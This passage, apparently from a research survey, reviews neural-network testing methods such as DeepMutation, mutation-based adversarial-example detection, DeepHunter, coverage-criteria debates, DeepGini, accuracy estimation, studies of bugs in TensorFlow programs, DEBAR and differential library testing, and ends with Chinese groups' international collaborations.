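The C&W column can serve as a rough control. Adding as many C&W images as BIM images hardly changed boundary coverage, so the near-tripling with BIM must come from the images themselves rather than their number. But C&W images also fool the network, and Ma and colleagues describe C&W as arguably the most effective of the attacks. Boundary coverage therefore seems to measure unusual activity inside the network that accompanies some wrong answers but not others.

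### DeepMutation: do the tests notice damage?

In mutation testing of an ordinary program, a tool might change a plus sign to a minus sign. The altered program is called a mutant, and a test "kills" it if the result differs from the original program's. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted this to neural networks. The authors came from the same six universities as DeepGauge's. They defined 16 ways to make a mutant, in two groups of eight:

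- **Changes before training.** The tool repeats, deletes, mislabels, reorders or adds noise to some training data, or it adds or removes part of the network in the training program. Each mutant then has to go through training, which can take hours.
- **Changes after training.** The tool alters the finished network, for example by adding noise to some weights, swapping two neurons or reversing a neuron's sign. This needs no retraining.

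The usual score does not work well here, because a large set of images nearly always contains one that a mutant gets wrong. DeepMutation therefore counts classes. The tests kill a class of a mutant if the original network recognises some image of that class and the mutant does not. The score is

killed classes ÷ (number of mutants × number of classes).

Suppose a network that classifies ten digits has two mutants, and the tests kill all ten classes of one and four of the other. The score is 14/20, or 70%, whereas the usual score would be 100%. The score excludes mutants that misclassify more than 20% of the images, since almost any test would expose them.

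To check the mutation score, the researchers compared a test set drawn evenly from all ten classes with one that took about 80% of its images from a single class, expecting the even set to be better. They tested two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, using sets of 5,000 training images or 1,000 test images, and repeated each draw five times. The even set had the higher mutation score every time.

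This check is fairly easy to pass, because a score that counts classes naturally favours a set with more images from every class. The mutants' average error rate is better evidence because it does not count classes. It was also higher for the even set in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (4.55% against 4.30% in one case).

On the CIFAR-10 network, mutants made before training misclassified 17.2% of 1,000 test images but only 3.8% of 5,000 training images. Ma and colleagues conclude that a larger test set is not always better. The training images were probably a poor test because these mutants had learned from nearly the same images.

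### Using mutants to detect adversarial examples

Mutants can also help while a network is in use. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* that a slightly altered network is much more likely to change its answer for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image. They worked at Zhejiang University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with support from a Huawei laboratory in Singapore.

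Their measure is the label change rate, the share of mutants that label an input differently from the original network. The team mutated networks after training and used only mutants that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy. When they reversed 1% of the neurons in an MNIST network, the average rate was 1.3% for ordinary images, 12.1% for C&W examples and 47.6% for FGSM examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how attacks work. An attack tries to change an image as little as possible, so it usually stops just past the boundary between two classes. Altering the network shifts that boundary slightly, which can put the image back on its original side. Most ordinary images are further from any boundary. Images that the network misclassified without any attack also had high rates, and the researchers count them as adversarial too.

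At run time, the detector runs the mutants one by one and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each disagreement counts more strongly for an attack than each agreement counts against one. With the team's MNIST settings, their formula implies that 15 disagreements in a row are enough to raise an alarm, but clearing an image takes about 320 agreements in a row. Ordinary images therefore take longer to check, as the researchers note.

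| Dataset | Adversarial examples detected | Ordinary images wrongly flagged | Average mutants used per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 10.3% | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 26.0% | 86 |

These results are for mutants with reversed neurons, which detect attacks best of the four types. Once the mutants exist, a check takes less than a tenth of a second. The false alarms are a serious drawback, since a CIFAR-10 system would hold back about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

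The team's earlier method, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018), changed the input at random and left the network unchanged. Neither method is always better. For C&W examples on CIFAR-10, the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random ordinary image was 93% with altered networks and 84% with altered inputs. For FGSM examples, it was 90% with altered networks and 91% with altered inputs.

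All the attacks in these experiments were designed to fool the classifier, and none was adapted to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could push an image further past the classifier's decision boundary, where mutants would be less likely to give conflicting labels. This would require a larger change to the image, but the detection rates give little indication of how often such an attack would succeed.

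### DeepHunter: fuzzing guided by coverage

A fuzzer for ordinary software changes inputs at random, runs the program, and keeps any input that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built a fuzzer of this kind for neural networks. Four of the ten authors were at Nanyang Technological University. Ma was again at Harbin, the only institution in mainland China, and others worked at Carnegie Mellon, Illinois, Kyushu and the chip maker NVIDIA. DeepHunter repeats these steps:

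1. **Choose a seed.** The first seeds are ordinary images that the network classifies correctly. DeepHunter stores them in batches, since a network can process many images at once, and prefers batches that it has rarely used. Within a batch, it makes more attempts with images that have changed little so far.
2. **Transform it.** DeepHunter picks one of eight changes at random. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).
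3. **Check that its meaning survives.** An image may go through only one change that moves pixels. Changes to pixel values may affect a few pixels by any amount, or many pixels by a limited amount.
4. **Run the network.** If the answer is wrong, DeepHunter saves the image as a failure and does not change it further.
5. **Keep it if coverage grows.** The remaining images form a new batch. It joins the pool of seeds only if it reaches something that earlier tests did not.

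The limits in step 3 depend on two settings. With settings of 10% of the pixels and 20% of the brightness range, for example, a 784-pixel MNIST image would pass if at most 78 pixels changed, by any amount, or if every change was smaller than 51 brightness levels. After a rotation, DeepHunter compares later versions with the rotated image, because its pixels no longer line up with the original's.

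This check assumes that small changes preserve an image's meaning. No one checked every image, so some recorded failures may be images that people would misread too. Local robustness has the same problem when ε is large.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did this with each of six coverage criteria: neuron coverage, four from DeepGauge, and a new one for the least active neurons in each layer.

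| Criterion guiding the search | Average coverage at the start | Average coverage at the end | Failures found, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The fuzzer finds failures, and it works on networks far larger than most verifiers can handle. But larger gains in coverage did not mean more failures. Coverage rose most with k-multisection, which found fewer failures than any other criterion except plain neuron coverage. Bottom-k had the smallest rise and found the most failures. A likely explanation is that slight variations of an image can cover many of k-multisection's narrow sections without bringing the network closer to an error.

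The 2018 experiments compare the criteria with each other but not with a fuzzer that ignores coverage, so they cannot show how many of the failures DeepHunter would have found just by changing images at random.

DeepHunter also found differences between a network and its quantised version, in which some or all weights had 16 bits instead of 32. None of the starting images gave different answers before and after this change, but DeepHunter generated images that did for every network, usually tens or hundreds of them. On ResNet-50 with top-k coverage, the number reached almost 59,000 when half or all of the weights were shortened, compared with 22 when only 1% were. This looks more like a general fault in the quantised network than thousands of separate weak points.

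### The case against coverage

Developers want high coverage because they expect it to mean that few faults remain. In 2019, Li and colleagues at Nanjing University (not the group that developed DeepPAC) argued that structural coverage criteria could be misleading for neural networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Li's group found adversarial examples spread throughout the space that the criteria divide into sections.

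This finding weakens the analogy with programs. Testers divide up a space of inputs because inputs in the same part should behave alike, so that a few tests can stand for the rest. If nearly every section contains both correctly classified images and adversarial examples, one successful test in a section is little evidence that the network handles the section's other inputs correctly. Cutting the range into 10,000 sections instead of five does not help unless the sections separate right answers from wrong ones.

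Dong and colleagues at Tianjin University, Zhejiang University, Huawei and two universities in Singapore ran a large experiment to test the link to robustness. Four of them had also developed the mutation-based detector, so the criticism came from researchers who worked on testing.

They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack. This gave 100 networks, including the originals. For each network, they calculated up to 25 measures, including eight of coverage and two of robustness. The first robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer can change. The second is a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the network can amplify a change in its input. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

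The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of networks and asks whether the one with higher coverage is also the more robust. The result is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and 0 if it is true of half. The main findings were:

- Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage is the more robust one in only about 35% of pairs.
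- Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant.
- The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one, for strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.
- When retraining examples raised coverage more, the network's robustness did not improve more. For top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, it improved less.

Dong and colleagues ran the same test images on every network, so their first three results show whether networks in which those images reach more neurons are more robust. A tester, however, has one network and wants to know which set of images would reveal more of its faults. A criterion could help identify that set even if it didn't predict which networks are more robust.

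The retraining result is closer to practical use, because developers would normally retrain a network on the failures their tests find. Dong and colleagues suggest that the benefit is uncertain because retraining may produce what is in effect a new network with different weaknesses, whereas fixing a bug in a program changes a few lines.

The study's robustness measures also have limits. The CLEVER score is an estimate, and for the slowest networks the team calculated it from only 50 images. The Lipschitz constant is a product of each layer's worst case, so it can be far too high. Some correlations also reversed in the GoogLeNet family, whose networks are wider than the others. The study is good evidence against using coverage to measure robustness, but it does not rule out a useful link for some other criterion or type of network.

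### A reply from Hong Kong, and its critics

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology accepted much of this criticism and blamed the existing criteria. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argued in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that neurons in a layer work together, so tests should be judged by the distribution of the whole layer's outputs. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it should reflect how neurons vary together, work without thresholds or other settings, and be quick to update. Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), meets all eight.

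NLC is based on covariance, which measures how much two neurons' outputs vary together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. For a layer with m neurons, NLC averages the absolute covariances of all m² pairs. The network's NLC is the sum of these averages over all layers. Tests that produce more varied activity receive a higher value.

The paper appeared at ICSE in 2023. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), a detailed rebuttal from universities in Switzerland, Britain and South Korea, appeared at the same conference. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote the rebuttal, had earlier proposed a rival criterion. The rebuttal's main objection is that adding tests can lower NLC, although it should never lower a coverage score.

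Suppose two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, so the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the four tests together check more than the first two. Yuan and colleagues had seen this problem and therefore updated NLC only when it increased. With this rule, however, the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the value rises from 25 to 62.5, but if they come second, it stays at 100.

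Kim and colleagues measured how much image order affects NLC by shuffling the same test images 20 times. NLC varied by up to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 networks and up to 10.4% on ImageNet networks, so a difference of a few percent between two test sets may reflect only the order of the images. They also found that the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC hardly measures the other layers.

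Adding up covariances also loses information. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In the first case, the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, which have no covariance with each other. In the second case, the first and third neurons have a covariance of 2, and the second has none with either. NLC is the same in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the outputs fill. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. But it takes longer to compute, and it can still fall when tests are added.

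The two teams also disagree about how to tell whether a criterion works. Yuan and colleagues ranked several test sets by expected coverage, then checked which criteria gave the same order. For example, they took 1,000 test images and added adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. They expected this set to have lower coverage than the full set of 10,000 ordinary images, and only NLC gave that result.

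Kim and colleagues replied that images close to the boundary between two classes can be especially useful tests. In their experiment with 101 mutants of a network, a set of such altered images killed 46 mutants and the ordinary test set killed 44. That difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse. If the assumed order is doubtful, reproducing it is weak evidence for NLC.

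Other researchers measure coverage without using neurons. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Dola and colleagues (2023) that uses a second network to summarise each input as a set of features, then measures how many combinations of features the tests include. This measure correlated strongly with the number of faults found. Because it is based on the inputs and not on the network under test, it does not directly show which internal behaviour remains untested.

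### Where coverage remains useful

Coverage is still useful for generating tests. A fuzzer needs a signal for choosing which images to keep, and a new pattern of internal activity is a reasonable one even if it does not predict errors reliably. Kim and colleagues considered Yuan and colleagues' experiment on guiding a fuzzer with NLC sound, although they rejected the experiments that used NLC to rank test sets. To be useful in fuzzing, a criterion only has to lead to more or different failures than random changes would, which researchers can measure directly.

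Coverage can also reveal gaps in a test set. The 5,000 ordinary photographs in the DeepGauge experiment reached only 4.1% of ResNet-50's corner regions, so good accuracy on them is weak evidence of how the network behaves when its neurons leave their normal range. A developer could look for realistic inputs that reach those regions, such as photographs taken in fog or at night. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, as programmers do for each file, so that one layer's result does not obscure the others.

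A high coverage figure does not show that a network is robust, and developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing, as the space standard does with statement coverage. A high mutation score is more informative, because it shows that the tests detect known changes. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage criteria by whether they give higher scores to test sets that find more faults, either real or deliberately introduced. They note that most studies have used only adversarial examples for this, whereas developers also worry about coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings. No comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet, so such comparisons depend largely on artificial ones.

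## Choosing test inputs and finding bugs in deep-learning software

Running a neural network on a new input is easy, but checking its answer can take a lot of work because a person usually has to supply the correct one. According to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019), labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years. In medicine, a single label may require a biopsy. Researchers in Nanjing and Tianjin have therefore looked for ways to test networks with fewer labels. Others, in Beijing, Tianjin and Hong Kong, have studied bugs in the ordinary software that builds and runs networks.

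### DeepGini: labelling uncertain inputs first

DeepGini, from Nanjing University, Ant Financial and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), ranks unlabelled inputs by how unsure the network is about them. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For N classes, DeepGini calculates

ξ = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

If someone picked two classes at random according to these probabilities, ξ would be the chance that they differed. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5, while (0.9, 0.1) gives 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. Testers label the inputs with the highest scores first. Feng and colleagues give an example with three classes:

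| Input | Probabilities | ξ | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 3 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 4 |

The researchers tested DeepGini on eight networks and four image datasets, and compared it with rankings based on coverage criteria. They scored each ranking from 0 (all misclassified images last) to 1 (all first), so a random order would average about 0.5. On one small network with 10,000 MNIST images, DeepGini scored 0.984 in less than half a second. The best coverage-based ranking scored 0.658. Ranking by k-multisection coverage took more than nine hours and scored 0.599.

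Coverage ranks images poorly because many of them tie. With one version of top-k coverage, 86 of the 10,000 images were enough to reach the maximum, so the criterion could not distinguish among the rest. Several criteria had almost identical ratings of about 0.638, which suggests that the program left tied images in a fixed order. We can therefore learn little from the ratings about how the criteria differ, but DeepGini's lead over a random order is too large to be due to chance.

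Feng and colleagues also used DeepGini to choose images for retraining. They split a set of adversarial examples in half, ranked one half, added its top 10% to the training data and measured accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy across the eight networks was 96% with DeepGini and 83% to 85% with coverage-based ranking. Both halves came from the same attacks, so the result does not show how accurate the retrained networks would be against a new attack.

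DeepGini's main weakness is that it depends on the network's own probabilities. If a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.97 and the other two classes 0.02 and 0.01, the score is only about 0.06, so DeepGini ranks the input near the bottom. Users are also least likely to question such confident errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong class may receive the highest probability, and that DeepGini finds many misclassified inputs but not all.

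### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

Inputs chosen because a network is likely to get them wrong give a misleadingly low estimate of its accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues, from the Nanjing group that had criticised coverage criteria earlier in 2019, addressed the separate problem of estimating accuracy in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, published that year. They use "operational testing" to mean measuring how well a trained network performs where people will use it.

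Their example is a hospital that wants to use another provider's network to tell malignant from benign scans. The hospital has many scans of its own patients but can label only a few. The simplest way to estimate the network's accuracy on these scans is to label a random sample. If the true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Halving that error takes a sample of 400.

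Li and colleagues first tried to improve on random sampling by using the network's confidence. They divided the inputs into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and took 20%, 40% and 40% of their sample from these groups. The method worked well only when the network was reliable. On three ordinary MNIST networks, the variance of the estimate was 20% to 38% of that of random sampling. When they trained networks on data in which two digits had swapped labels, such as 8 and 0, the variance was about three to four times that of random sampling.

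Their preferred method uses the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of confidence. It works as follows:

1. Divide each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections, and count how many of the unlabelled inputs fall into each.
2. Start with 30 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five inputs, and add the group that brings the sample's distribution over the sections closest to that of the full set.
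4. Repeat the third step until the labelling budget runs out, then label the sample and calculate its accuracy.

Li and colleagues' method tries to represent each section in proportion to how often it occurs in use, whereas coverage would reward a sample for reaching every section, however rare. In 20 experiments, the method's average variance was between 37.5% and 70.8% of random sampling's. Li and colleagues therefore report that it needs about half as many labels for the same precision. The smallest saving, about 30%, was on a network that was already almost 99% accurate.

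PACE, from Tianjin University and the University of Texas at Dallas, chooses typical examples instead. In *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues describe how PACE groups similar inputs and takes the most representative ones from each group, in proportion to the group's size. It also selects a varied set of the inputs that belong to no group. It always makes the same selection for the same network and data.

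Chen and colleagues compared PACE with random sampling and with Li's method on 24 combinations of network and test set. The networks included image classifiers, networks that steer a car and a speech recogniser. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate in percentage points.

| Labelled inputs | Random sampling | Li's method | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.80 | 4.41 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.59 |
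| 180 | 2.44 | 2.63 | 1.18 |

On average, PACE was about as accurate with 50 labels as random sampling was with 180. It had the smallest error of the methods compared in 295 of 336 cases.

The comparison was much less favourable to Li's method than the original experiments were. Li's method was slightly better than random sampling with up to 90 labels and slightly worse with 100 or more. With 180 labels, it still had a smaller error on inputs deliberately altered to imitate a change in operating conditions (2.48 points against 2.81), but it did worse on unaltered inputs and on automatically generated ones. The claim that it halves the number of labels therefore does not hold across this wider range of tests.

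PACE's error can rise when testers label more inputs. In one of the 24 combinations, it was 0.92 points with 50 labels, 7.08 with 110 and 0.73 with 180. Chen and colleagues attribute such swings to imperfect grouping and to rounding when a small sample is divided among the groups. PACE's single fixed selection also lacks the standard margin of error that comes with a random sample, so a hospital could not tell from the estimate alone whether the error was small or large.

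Later methods try to combine the two aims or avoid new labelling. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents DeepEST, which looks for failures while also estimating overall accuracy. On four networks and three datasets, its estimates were accurate, and it generally exposed far more errors than existing sampling methods. *Aries* (2022) estimates accuracy on new data without new labels, which saves effort but requires assuming that the network's behaviour on older, labelled data is a good guide to the new data.

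### Bugs in TensorFlow programs

Some failures come from bugs in the programs that developers write to define a network, feed it data and train it, usually with a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. For *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 175 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow, 87 from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and 88 from 11 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Four of the researchers were at Peking University and one was at HKUST.

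| Cause | Bugs | Caused an error or crash | Gave poor or unexpected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new TensorFlow version changed a function | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong network structure or settings | 38 | 4 | 23 |
| Incorrect use of a TensorFlow function | 33 | 27 | 2 |
| Arrays of mismatched shape | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding of how TensorFlow runs a program | 17 | 3 | 10 |
| Inefficient structure | 3 | 1 | 0 |
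| Other, mostly ordinary programming mistakes | 16 | 12 | 2 |

The remaining bugs made programs slow or had no known symptom. The most common cause of bugs overall was a software update, which is a familiar problem in all programming. Bugs caused by updates were easy to notice because they all produced an error. Mistakes in the network's structure or settings were much harder to notice because most of them only made the results worse.

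In one example, a developer's classifier never exceeded 69% accuracy, and about 69% of the inputs belonged to one class. He suspected that the network always gave the same answer, so he tried different training settings. The accuracy figure was wrong because of a bug in the code that counted correct answers, and the recommended fix was to convert the network's raw scores into probabilities before counting.

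Only 82 of the 175 bugs, or 47%, crashed the program every time. For the others, one wrong answer was not enough to reveal a bug, because even a correctly programmed network makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that developers instead relied on overall accuracy and on whether it improved during training. Random choices in training made some bugs hard to reproduce. Others had no visible effect on accuracy, and developers found some of these only by reading the code.

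Zhang and colleagues collected their sample in 2017 and 2018, when TensorFlow was changing quickly, and it contains only bugs that someone had noticed and discussed, so the percentages do not describe TensorFlow programs in general. The study still identifies a large class of failures that robustness research leaves out. A verifier needs a finished network, so it cannot find a fault that stops training, and it does not examine the code that measures accuracy.

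### DEBAR: finding numerical bugs before training

One bug in the TensorFlow study came from the expression y × log(p), which is common in training programs. Here y is 0 or 1, and p is a probability from the network. If y is 0 and p becomes so small that the computer rounds it to 0, the expression becomes 0 times minus infinity, which is undefined. The program ran normally on its original data but crashed on another dataset after about 8,000 training steps, and the error message pointed to a different part of the program. Adding a tiny constant to p before taking the logarithm fixed the bug.

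Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* that some programs on a shared company platform ran for a long time before failing, which wasted processing, storage and network capacity.

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), from Peking University, NUDT and HKUST, presents DEBAR, a tool that looks for numerical bugs before training starts. It uses abstract interpretation, the technique behind much of the verification work at ISCAS and NUDT. Since the weights do not exist yet, DEBAR assigns a range of possible values to each weight and input. It then checks whether an operation could receive a dangerous value, such as zero in a division or a negative number in a square root.

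The researchers illustrate it with a program that creates rectangles and divides by their areas. Each corner is the rectangle's centre, c, plus or minus an offset, o. Suppose that every coordinate of c lies between −1 and 1, and that every offset lies between 1 and 2:

- **Intervals alone.** The left edge, c − o, lies between −3 and 0, and the right edge, c + o, between 0 and 3. Subtracting one range from the other puts the width between 0 and 6. The area could then be zero, so the tool gives a false alarm.
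- **Intervals with formulas.** The width is (c + o) − (c − o) = 2o, which lies between 2 and 4. The height has the same range, so the area lies between 4 and 16 and the division is safe.

If the offset could be zero, both methods would correctly report a bug. Keeping the formulas prevents the same loss of information that symbolic propagation prevents in robustness verification.

DEBAR also saves time by grouping numbers that go through the same operations and storing one range for each group. When the researchers tracked every number separately, 33 of 57 network designs exceeded a 30-minute limit. DEBAR analysed each design in less than three minutes. One design had 1.04 billion weights, far more than the networks in the verification experiments, and took only four seconds. This was possible because DEBAR checks a much simpler property than a robustness verifier does and does not need exact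 weights, and because the design contained only one operation that needed checking.

Nine of the designs had known numerical bugs, and DEBAR found them all without a false alarm. On the other 48, it gave 529 warnings, of which the researchers judged 299 to be correct. They confirmed 204 by constructing inputs and weights that triggered the error, 52 from fixes developers had proposed, and 43 by reasoning about the design. Without the formulas, false alarms would have risen from 230 to 641.

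One mistake can affect many operations, so the 299 correct warnings do not represent 299 separate bugs. They came from only ten of the designs, and 202 of them came from a single design. DEBAR should not miss an error in the operations it checks if the assumed ranges are correct. However, it checked only a short list of operations, which included logarithms, exponentials, divisions and square roots but not multiplication.

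Two later tools also address numerical bugs. GRIST, by Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), tries to trigger them. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) adds automatic fixing, and lists DEBAR and GRIST as the only earlier automatic approaches that its authors knew of.

### LEMON and the testing of libraries

A correct program can still fail if the library it uses has a bug. Libraries are difficult to test directly because nobody knows in advance exactly which numbers a large network should produce. Differential testing avoids this problem by running the same network on several libraries and comparing the results. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one library may be wrong.

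Mu, Zhai and colleagues trace the development of this approach in *DevMuT* (2025). CRADLE, the first such tool to test libraries with whole networks, ran existing networks on different libraries through Keras, a common interface. In 2020, a team at Tianjin University presented LEMON, which creates new networks by changing existing ones. LEMON takes its changes from the mutation-testing tool DeepMutation, but uses the altered networks themselves as tests. A guided random search chooses which changes to make.

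*Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) later reported that LEMON explored only a small part of a library, because its changes to the original networks reached only five more library functions. LEMON could add a layer only if the layer's output had the same shape as its input, which ruled out most layers. The paper's tool, FreeFuzz, tests library functions one at a time. Given the same starting networks, it covered more of the library's code than LEMON within 20 minutes and was 75 times faster.

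*Muffin* (2022) points out that LEMON tests how a library computes a network's answers, but not the two stages of training in which the library measures the error and works backwards to adjust the weights. Muffin generates new networks and tests all three stages. The paper also argues that testing single layers is not enough, which conflicts with the case for FreeFuzz. The two approaches probably find different bugs, because testing functions one at a time covers more of the library's functions, while testing whole networks can reveal faults that appear only when layers interact.

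*COMET* (2022) measured how varied the networks from earlier generators were. These networks covered at most 34.1% of the possible kinds of layer input, 25.9% of the parameter values and 15.6% of the layer sequences, so COMET uses coverage to guide the generation of more varied networks. *DevMuT*, which comes mainly from Nanjing University, changes networks in the ways developers commonly do, so that the tests resemble real use more closely.

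A difference between two libraries is not always a bug. They may set starting values differently or expect data in another format, so someone has to investigate each report. Studies of confirmed bugs give a better idea of what goes wrong inside libraries:

- *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) examined 1,000 bugs in four libraries and found that they differed greatly from bugs in the programs that use them. The researchers used their findings to build a prototype tester, TenFuzz, which discovered three unknown bugs in TensorFlow.
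- *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks* (2023) examined 1,497 bugs in MXNet, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Data bugs were the most common of 12 types. Between 16.0% and 31.4% of each library's bugs involved more than one programming language, usually Python together with C or C++.

Deep-learning compilers, such as TVM, are another possible source of faults. They translate a network into efficient code for a particular processor, so a compiler bug can change the results even if the developer's program is correct. Robustness proofs usually cover the mathematical function defined by a network's weights. If a library or compiler makes the software compute a different function, the proof does not apply to that software.

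## Ties with researchers and competitions abroad

Much of the research described so far had authors in more than one country. DeepPAC came from Beijing, Nanjing and Belfast, and DeepMutation came from six universities, of which only Harbin is in mainland China. Conferences and researchers' careers also connect the Chinese groups with colleagues abroad. But institutions in China have played only a small part in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools.

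### Careers between China and abroad

DLV's first author, Xiaowei Huang, is a professor at Liverpool and previously worked at Oxford and the University of New South Wales. His Liverpool page lists no post in China but many contacts there. He spoke in Beijing in December 2017 and at Nanjing University in September 2018. A lecturer from the China University of Mining and Technology and a visitor from Renmin University each spent about a year with his group in 2019 and 2020. He also directs prospective doctoral students to a scholarship that Liverpool offers with the China Scholarship Council, a government body.

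Some of his students went on to work in China. Wei Huang completed a doctorate in 2023 on the verification and validation of machine learning and moved to Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing. Kaiwen Cai, who worked on autonomous systems, finished in 2024 and joined the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

Xiangru Zhong moved from China to the United States. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists him at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, as a member of the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists him at the University of Illinois. He was the team's student leader in 2025 and 2026, alongside Huan Zhang, its faculty adviser at Illinois.

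Yujie Yang is affiliated with both Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon. He and colleagues at the two universities proposed a set of test problems for the competition.

Xiaowei Huang's group at Liverpool has extended its work from verification to frontier AI safety. It started with exact verification, then turned to statistical guarantees because exact methods did not scale to large networks. It now also works on language models and AI agents. One of its projects is part of the Alignment Project, a funding programme led by the UK AI Security Institute. The group is developing ways to estimate how often agents deceive people or are jailbroken, meaning that a prompt gets around their safeguards. This work clearly links the two fields, but it is based in Britain, and co-writing a robustness paper with the Liverpool group does not show that Chinese researchers work on frontier safety.

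### Who writes with whom

Three of the most active Chinese groups have had different partners abroad:

| Group in mainland China | Partner abroad | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| ISCAS | University of Liverpool | Symbolic propagation (2019), PRODeep (2020), DeepInc (2025), repair by patches (2025) |
| ISCAS | Saarland University, Germany | PRODeep (2020) |
| ISCAS | Queen's University Belfast | DeepPAC (2021) |
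| ISCAS and Zhejiang University | University of Manchester | VeRe (2024) |
| Zhejiang University | Singapore University of Technology and Design | Detecting adversarial examples with mutants (2018) |
| Zhejiang University | University of Illinois | Survey of robustness certification |
| Tianjin University | Two universities in Singapore | Study of coverage and robustness (2019) |
| Tianjin University | University of Texas at Dallas | PACE |

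The partnership between ISCAS and Liverpool has lasted longest, and it helps to explain the links with Belfast and Manchester. Youcheng Sun was a postdoctoral researcher in Xiaowei Huang's group in 2018 and 2019, then co-wrote the DeepPAC paper while at Belfast and the VeRe paper while at Manchester. ISCAS's links with three of the four foreign universities it worked with therefore trace back to Huang's group. The fourth, Saarland, took part in only one of these projects.

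Singapore matters more for testing. The two studies in the table with partners there share four authors, and researchers at Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, worked on Ma Lei's early testing papers.

In 2022, Zhang Min, who leads a group at East China Normal University, co-wrote a paper with Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz, developers of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The paper is about making a verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs address a weakness of the ISCAS tools, which may report a false proof because of rounding errors. The organisers of VNN-COMP cite the paper in their discussion of future rules and hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool.

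### Conferences

Foreign and Chinese researchers also meet at conferences in China. SETTA, a symposium on dependable software, began in Nanjing in 2015 and publishes its proceedings in English. ICFEM, an international conference on formal methods, met in Shenzhen in 2019, and Xiaowei Huang helped organise its workshop on AI and formal methods.

The competition has its own conference, the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which meets alongside CAV. Since 2025, teams have been able to publish short papers about their tools and benchmarks in its proceedings. Members of the tool teams review these papers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), so a group that enters no tool has no members on the review committee.

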